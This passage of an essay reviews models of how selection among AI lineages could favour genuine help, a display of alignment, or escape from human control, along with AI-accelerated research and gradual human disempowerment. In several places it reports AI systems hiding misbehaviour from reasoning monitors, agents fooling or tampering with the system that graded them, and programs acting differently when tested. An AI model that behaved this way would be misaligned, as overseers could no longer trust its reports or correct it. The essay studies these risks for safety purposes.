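However, evaluators make mistakes, and an AI lineage has alternatives to helping. It can put on a display that makes it look aligned, or it can find ways to copy itself outside human control. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. The table shows growth as a fraction of what an unpenalised self-directed lineage would achieve.

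| Penalty | Self-directed | Really helpful | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Real help wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Self-direction wins if the penalty is weaker. If it is stronger, display wins, because evaluators mistakenly penalise a tenth of the helpful instances and those mistaken penalties become too large. There would be no upper limit if evaluators made no errors, so better evaluation is safer than harsher punishment.

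There is already some evidence of display and escape. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it. They also cite the 2026 test that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents took part, and much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Both cases show that AI systems have alternatives to honest help, though neither shows selection over many generations.

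### After the restrictions end

If restrictions work and most AI systems become helpful, but people then lose control over copying, selection starts to favour whatever spreads best under the new conditions. Suppose people restore instances at random and offer no rewards, and a fully aligned type leaves 5% fewer copies per generation than a self-directed type. The ratio of aligned to self-directed systems then falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 AI generations (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077), which could pass within a single human generation.

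The decline is much slower if people continue to target restoration. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, in which selection eventually favoured aligned shares of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. During the first human generation after the restrictions ended, the average share never fell below 0.87. The share typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years, to come close to its final value.

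That delay would give people time to respond, but it could also mislead them. In the case that ended at 0.20, the AI systems would have looked safely helpful for decades before the share fell below the third that humans needed in that simulation. AI development might also change so much over several centuries that the forecast would no longer apply.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

One doubtful assumption is that instances of the same lineage choose independently whether to help. Copies of one model may well behave alike, and a lineage whose instances all do the same thing can't hedge by having only some of them help. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the inputs of the worked example and no self-restoration, it favours none unless targeting accuracy rises from 90% to about 92.5%. Coordination therefore raises the accuracy people have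 to achieve, but above that level the whole lineage would be aligned, which would be more than enough for human survival.

Lo and Zhao also assume their equation for human growth rather than deriving it from how people work, eat or raise children. It measures help and harm only by their effect on population size, so an AI companion that made people happy but childless would count as harmful, and a system that bred humans like cattle would count as helpful. The equation also assumes that the human population would grow without AI. Many countries already have too few births to replace the parents, and if γ were zero or negative, humans would need more help from AI.

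Nobody has good estimates of the other inputs. The chance of failure is especially uncertain, because there is no record of an event wiping out every instance of a lineage without people restoring it. Companies can store copies of a model's weights in several places, so such events may be very rare. If p were 0.001 and helping still meant a 5% loss, the favoured share could not exceed 2%. Making AI infrastructure more reliable would therefore weaken this incentive to help people.

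To test the result's sensitivity, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of inputs from wide ranges, assuming no self-restoration and unlimited exposure. The favoured share was high enough for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward worth 20% of an instance's normal resources raised this to 36.4%. Without the reward, more frequent failures, better targeting, help that used fewer resources and a lower share required for survival together raised it to 99.7%. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges, so these figures are not probabilities of human survival, but they suggest that restoration alone is a fragile basis for coexistence and that regular rewards are a stronger one.

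### A model in which both sides benefit

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more optimistic about cooperation. The simulations track human well-being, AI development, the strength of governance, and conflict. In the model, humans and AI support each other's growth, while governance restrains conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination, and 7.0% to a state that benefited neither side much. The similarity to Lo and Zhao's 52% is a coincidence, since their figure counts sequences of failures from one starting point.

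The initial level of AI development mattered most. Simulations that started at low or moderate levels usually ended in coexistence, while those that started at high levels tended to end in domination. The standard case scored 0.991 for coexistence. The score fell to 0.320 without governance and to 0.352 with excessive governance, which held back useful AI.

Chakraborty also proves that a stable balance exists if the forces that restrain the system outweigh the strongest mutual reinforcement between humans and AI. Without enough restraint, closer dependence can therefore make the relationship less stable. But in the proof, a balance is any state that no longer changes, so humans could be badly off in one.

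Chakraborty builds mutual benefit into this model from the start, and doesn't ask whether an AI lineage that helps humans would lose out to one that doesn't, the problem Lo and Zhao set out to solve. The simulations therefore show what governance could achieve if both sides kept contributing, but give little reason to expect that AI systems would.

### Dependence without honesty

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, AI systems need computing power from people to reproduce, but this dependence doesn't guarantee that they help people honestly. If being capable and deceiving evaluators each add to the computing power a system receives, selection favours both.

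Long-run success depends on how well a system's whole line of descendants does, which may differ from how well the system itself does. Steady improvement isn't certain, because a program could design a worse successor, which could design one worse still. But success does converge on the highest level within reach if every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself, and if there is an upper limit on how well any program can do. Success here means getting computing power from people, which may not be the same as being good for them.

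The paper's suggested remedy is to allocate computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. That should work well for tasks such as arithmetic, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to write an objective test for whether a system has made people's lives better, and a system that passed a poor test could be harmful without deceiving anyone. The model also doesn't let AI systems communicate with each other or adjust to what people do, both of which could make deception easier.

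### What would humans get in a bargain?

An AI could need humans and still treat them badly, even without deception. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI as two parties that divide a fixed stock of resources. In this model, an AI that doesn't care about humans gives them resources only to keep up its own output. If it could produce a fraction θ of that output without them, it would never give them more than 1 − θ of the resources.

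Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's formula, humans then need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If a fifth is also enough to keep them working, a bargain can benefit both sides until the AI can produce 80% of its output alone.

Even then, humans might not get that bargain. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them just enough to keep them supplying what it needs. If humans would lose land or energy without a deal, they might have to accept less than they had before AI, even though the AI depended on them completely.

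Butler's own example of the horse shows that a population can shrink when it is no longer needed. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People weren't hostile to horses but stopped breeding so many. A common reply is that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, so it will be worth leaving some work to them even if AI does everything better. Mohseni accepts that this may be true, but what humans add must also be worth more than the resources they need to live as well as before.

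An AI that didn't need humans might leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that humans would then lose nothing, provided that the AI took nothing they had. An AI whose goals have no natural limit is less likely to meet that condition, since it could outbid people for land, energy and materials without attacking them. Mohseni's standard is stricter than survival, since humans could be worse off than before AI and still number in the billions. The model is therefore better at predicting poverty than extinction.

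Mohseni's result about selection resembles Lo and Zhao's. If AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, a selfish variant, which leaves nothing for humans, spreads unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share that helpful variants give away. Suppose helpful variants leave humans 20% of their resources. If monitors catch half of the selfish variants and take 30% of what they have, the expected penalty is only 15%, and the selfish variants take over. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, selfish variants also weaken the monitoring as they spread.

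A party whose power is growing also can't easily commit to keeping today's terms once it is stronger. Mohseni therefore recommends binding AI systems to future terms while people can still halt their development. The arrangement would have to hold even if those systems later outthink its enforcers.

Lo and Zhao treat humans mostly as one population, but AI systems depend on some people much more than on others. Mohseni shows that if several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Only a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, keeps its bargaining power. In one of Mohseni's calculations, such a group stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else has to rely much earlier on the AI caring about them. AI systems could depend on a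 chip manufacturer for decades, and that still wouldn't protect a farmer whose land they could use.

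## What changes when a designed system does the selecting?

An AI system that doesn't need people may still treat them well, as long as people decide which AI systems to keep. People now make that decision, much as a breeder decides which sheep to keep. AI systems would take over the breeder's role if they chose which AI systems to build next, or which people got jobs, loans and medical care.

Both arrangements can exist at once. Suppose hiring software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top ten. She can overrule the software, but she never looks at the 490 people it rejected. The number of selectors matters too. Recruiters with different tastes at fifty companies give an unusual applicant fifty chances, but if all the companies use the same software, the applicant may in effect have only one. Selection of this kind changes who prospers without changing anyone's genes, so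 it can take effect within months.

### How much do AI systems already shape their successors?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data on the models, computing power and staff of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, the pace without that help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

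The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the labour alone speeds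 up the search by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, so making it two to three times faster would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because researchers use up the easier ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

METR measured how fast the models improve, not who decides which ones to keep. People at Anthropic still make that decision. But if AI systems propose and test most of the changes, people choose only from the options those systems give them, like a breeder limited to rams the flock has already selected. And if AI does ten times as much research while the number of people checking it stays the same, each result gets about a tenth as much human attention.

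People may also notice the shift late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving AI by themselves, less than a year away. Such extrapolations can easily be wrong, but people who want to keep control over the choice of successors may not have decades to arrange it.

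### What can a designer do that nature can't?

A designer's abilities undermine step 4 of the ape argument, the claim that AI's relationship to humans is roughly like humans' relationship to those apes. This also undermines the conclusion in step 5 that humanity could go on. The first three steps are unaffected because they describe past events.

A designer can look ahead, whereas natural selection can't favour a mutation because it will be useful in a thousand years. The changes that spread in the ape line therefore mostly had to help the animals that carried them, or at least do them little harm. A company can spend billions on a model before anyone has a use for it. Open Forum describes how a language model might even predict which abilities it will need in order to spread, then find code that provides them. Step 4 fails here because no ape planned for humans to exist, while whoever designs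 our successors can plan whether we survive alongside them.

A designer can also skip intermediate forms. Each of our ancestors had to survive with the body it had, whereas an engineer can take an engine apart and leave it in pieces for a month. The ape line could only change gradually, and the old kind always raised the new. Step 4 extends this gentle handover to AI, where nothing requires it.

When a developer finds an improvement, every copy of a model can have it by the next day. A useful gene took many generations to spread among apes, and families without it could acquire it by having children with its carriers. Step 4 fails because humans don't have time to absorb an AI system's improvements and can't acquire them through reproduction.

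A designer's ability to discard the old version and start afresh weakens the argument most. Natural selection can only modify what already exists, which is why people walk upright on a spine that evolved in animals that didn't. AI systems that took nothing from us would have no counterpart to step 2, the continuation of a line through offspring, so step 5 wouldn't follow however well those systems did.

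Finally, a designer can keep or discard a kind of creature for reasons unrelated to how well it survives and reproduces. A company may withdraw a popular model because it is expensive to run, and people pay to save rare animals that contribute nothing to the economy. The ancestral apes needed only to leave enough offspring. For humans, that might be neither enough nor necessary, because a designed selector could end a thriving population or preserve a helpless one, so step 4 fails again.

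Today's developers have these abilities only in part. They can copy and delete models at will, but according to an essay in TIME, researchers who once spoke of "designing" AI now speak of "steering" it. A selector that can plan ahead can also make wrong predictions.

### How quickly could people change by inheritance?

Some people hope that humans will keep up with AI by evolving. Breeders have a simple equation for how far a population moves in one generation:

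R = h²S

- **S**, the selection differential, is the difference between the average of the parents, counted by how many children they have, and the average of the whole population they come from.
- **h²**, the heritability, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences which parents reliably pass on.
- **R**, the response, is the difference between the average of the children and the average of their parents' whole generation.

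Suppose heritability is 0.4 and the parents average 0.5 standard deviations above the population. (The standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average.) Then R is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations. On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the parents would average 107.5 and their children 103. Raising the average by one standard deviation would take five generations, or 125 years at 25 years per generation.

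Selection this strong would already be harsh. If the trait follows a bell curve, it is roughly equivalent to the lowest-scoring 30% of people having no children and everyone else having equally many. If only the top 1% had children, S would rise to about 2.7 and the trait's average would move by about 1.1 standard deviations per generation, but each couple would need 200 children to keep the population from shrinking. The equation also assumes that heritability stays the same, which is reasonable for a few generations but not for hundreds.

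Selection could not realistically turn humans into something new within a few decades, while AI systems could go through dozens of generations in that time. Choosing among embryos could make selection stronger, but each round would still take a human generation. Gene editing, drugs and implants could work faster, but they all require someone to decide what counts as an improvement. That might be the patient, a parent, a government or an AI adviser whose suggestions everyone follows. If altered humans succeed us soon, their new form will be the result of somebody's choice. Nobody chose what apes became, so the ape case is no guide to whether that choice would be a good one.

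### Living under someone else's choice

Plenty of species already live in a world that a more intelligent species controls, and many of them are very numerous. Biologists use the term "synanthropes" for wild species that live alongside people without people having chosen to have them there. Rats are the standard example. City pigeons are a mixed case, because they largely descend from birds that people once bred and then lost interest in.

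| | Numbers | Welfare | Who decides which ones breed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dogs | Far more than there are wolves | Often good, though some breeds struggle to breathe | Mostly their owners |
| Maize | Enormous | Probably none to speak of | Farmers and seed companies |
| Meat chickens | Billions at any time | Mostly poor, and death comes within weeks | Breeding companies |
| Rats | Very large | Varies, and people poison them | The rats |
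| City pigeons | Large | Varies, and nobody looks after most of them | The pigeons |

A species' population size reveals little about its members' welfare, and animals that live well aren't necessarily free. A pet dog usually lives more comfortably than a rat but has much less control over its life, and a meat chicken has neither comfort nor freedom. Dependence on humans can become almost complete. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, discuss a proposed scale of domestication that such chickens fall outside because they no longer breed without human help. Maize also relies on people to reproduce, since its kernels stay on the cob until someone removes them.

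Even wild animals may depend on human choice more than they seem to. Spengler and Oliveira ask whether most species already count as domesticated if people could strip most of the Earth's surface but choose to preserve what remains. They mean this as an objection to the proposed scale, but it also describes the position humans would be in if AI systems had the same power.

An optimist could reply that humans would adapt to some niche of this kind, but adaptability would help only if AI systems already cared about us. The most attractive niche is the dog's, which dogs have because people enjoy their company and bred them to be enjoyable. Humans could fill it only if AI systems wanted us around, and whether they would depends on how people build them, which is again the question of alignment.

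Rats thrive in their niche without anyone's affection because our stores and rubbish contain what they eat, and because they breed faster than people can kill them. Humans have neither advantage. A world full of data centres would produce plenty of waste heat but little food, and people usually have one child at a time and take many years to raise it. We are also large and conspicuous, and large animals have generally done badly when a more capable species wanted their land. The niche argument is therefore a convincing reason why some humans might survive in neglected places, but a weak reason to expect billions to survive.

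People would also go on wanting freedom for a long time. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that cattle still kick when distressed and dogs still resist going to the vet, after thousands of years of breeding for docility. If an AI bred people for docility and shifted the trait by 0.2 standard deviations per generation, it would need centuries to make them much more docile. An AI that could edit human brains directly might not need to wait. The article also cites a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that recommends cuts of its own meat to diners because it was bred to want to be eaten. People altered to want what was done to them would report being content, but that would be no evidence that the people before them would have accepted the arrangement.

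AI could affect human evolution without anyone intending it. In an article for Worldcrunch, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares the growing variety of AI systems to microbes, plants and animals spreading through a landscape. The spread of AI may change which people have the most children. Possible effects include changes in brain size, attention span and personality, according to Neuroscience News. Brooks calls predicting evolution "a mug's game" and expects that cultural effects may outweigh genetic ones in the near term. The breeder's equation supports this expectation because it describes genetic change from one generation to the next, while a chatbot can change how people talk within a single generation.

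### Did evolution lose control of humans?

AI researchers also use evolution as a warning about training, with humans in the role of the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured ancestors who got more copies of their genes into later generations, through their own children or those of relatives. But it produced people who want other things, such as sweet food, sex and status. Pursuing these things used to help people survive and have children. Then people invented junk food and contraception, which let them have the pleasures without those results.

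Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what "training" favoured became a big one when technology improved. AI systems might likewise learn to pursue something that goes along with being helpful during training but leads them to act unhelpfully once they are more powerful.

*A lot of people want kids*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that many people's desire for children doesn't show that evolution succeeded, because almost nobody tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay donors, but a man who cared only about spreading his genes would pay to donate. In the most industrialised regions, births per woman fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023.

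"Lost control" is only a figure of speech, since natural selection never decided anything. Natural selection also continues today. If a strong wish for children is partly heritable, people who have it will leave more descendants and the wish will slowly become more common. Still, the example shows that a selection process can favour a behaviour for a very long time without producing creatures that care about the outcome it favours.

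Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected to this kind of analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), two years before the book came out. His main point is that evolution, unlike AI training, works on two levels. Genes set up a brain that then learns for itself. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while natural selection adjusts the genes slightly once per generation. Developers supervise AI training much more closely, because they adjust the network that will do the work and can check it as they go.

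Pope also denies that people who use contraception are an example of a trained system going wrong in new conditions. A modern person grows up and learns in the city, rather than being trained on the savannah and then moved there. The ancestral human and the modern one are therefore separate results of the same learning process in different surroundings. If that is right, we can't use the difference in their behaviour to predict how far a finished AI model will drift after training.

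This is in effect Hesse's test for analogies, which is whether the cause in the source case is also present in the target. Pope is largely right that it isn't. The numbers make the contrast look larger than it is, since many animals pass on some of what they have learned, as when a young chimpanzee watches its mother use tools. But the difference in supervision is real, and anyone who argues directly from human birth rates to a high chance of AI disaster has overlooked it.

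A narrower worry doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution. Developers reward a model's behaviour, but different goals can produce the same behaviour. When developers penalised misbehaviour in models' written reasoning, some models learned to hide it. This is better evidence for the worry than contraception is, because it comes from AI training.

Pope's argument doesn't rule out rapid change either. Pope named AI systems that contribute to AI research as a possible cause of a sudden speed-up in progress, and METR has since found this at Anthropic. Pope expected such a speed-up to be easier to manage than the human one, because people can run experiments on current systems and existing alignment methods would probably carry over to better models. That argument is weaker if the research moves faster than people can check it.

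### Does evolution continue inside a designed system?

A selector with foresight might seem to put an end to evolution. Remmelt Ellen, a writer on the limits of controlling AI, argues that it can't. The argument concerns fully autonomous AI, meaning a system that could maintain itself without people or any other living thing:

1. Such a system would consist of a huge number of parts, which would wear out and need replacing.
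2. The parts would differ in their software and in their physical details.
3. Some of these differences would make the parts that have them last longer, or lead the system to build more parts like them.
4. Those variants would become more common, even inside a single AI with a single goal.
5. Machines need different conditions from humans, so selection would favour effects on the environment that suit machines and may kill people.
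6. No control system could predict and correct all such effects.
7. So fully autonomous AI would eventually cause human extinction, within a few hundred years at most.

Steps 1 to 3 are plausible, and Ellen is right that having one owner or one goal doesn't make a system immune to selection. A human body is one individual, yet selection among its cells can produce cancer.

Step 4 requires that some useful variants exist and that they spread faster than the system removes them. Suppose a variant makes a part 5% more likely to leave a copy each time the system replaces its hardware. If inspections removed 5% of the variant's copies in each round, it would slowly disappear (1.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.998). The inspectors wouldn't need to find every copy or understand how the variant works. A body has to fight cancer with cells that also mutate, whereas an AI could compare its software with a stored original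 and undo any changes.

The time limit in step 7 is also doubtful. If nobody removed the variant, it would take about 283 rounds to grow from one part in a million to half of all parts. That would be about 1,400 years for hardware replaced every five years, but nine months for software that the system copies every day. Ellen doesn't calculate the rate, and the time depends almost entirely on the kind of variant.

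The argument is strongest for software that keeps learning. Such software is supposed to change, so there may be no correct original to compare it with. Inspectors could miss variants that look harmless in tests, as they did with the programs in Avida that behaved differently when they detected the test environment. But Step 6 overstates what a control system must do. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting when anyone will open a window. Preventing human extinction is far harder than heating a room, but there too it may be enough to notice dangerous changes in time and reverse them.

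Step 5 also needs more support. Refining silicon takes temperatures of around 1,400 °C, but that heat doesn't kill people outside the factory. Machines would endanger people mainly by taking land and energy on a very large scale, which they could do with or without evolution. A designed system whose aims required more land and energy could take them deliberately, long before selection among its parts had changed those aims.

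### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose control without any AI system setting out to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't work without human labour. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights.

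If AI systems do the work more cheaply, these reasons weaken. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Selection here acts on companies and states, and it removes their reliance on people. This could happen even if nobody wanted it and each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems with their makers wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

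Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, so one that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them, as a parasite dies with its host. AI systems that write and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going after it had ruined its followers.

People might not notice at first that they are losing influence, because they could be getting richer. If an economy's total income grew from 100 to 1,000 while the workers' share fell from 60% to 10%, workers' income would rise from 60 to 100, but the other 900 would go elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to "cattle in an industrial farm", which are fed and housed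 for purposes they don't understand.

The weakest part of this account is its assumption that people will do little in response. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs organise, and the fear of job losses can start a political conflict before the technology arrives. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

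Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence voters and governments, so resistance in one area may fail because of losses in another. This makes resistance harder but not pointless, and Jedlička is right that a forecast without any organised opposition is hard to believe.

Opposition from people who want to keep control over AI is most likely to work early, while companies and states still need them. A general strike would seriously threaten an economy that depends on human labour, but it would barely disturb one in which AI systems did nearly all the work. Likewise, a government that could replace its soldiers and officials with machines would have less to fear if they refused to obey.
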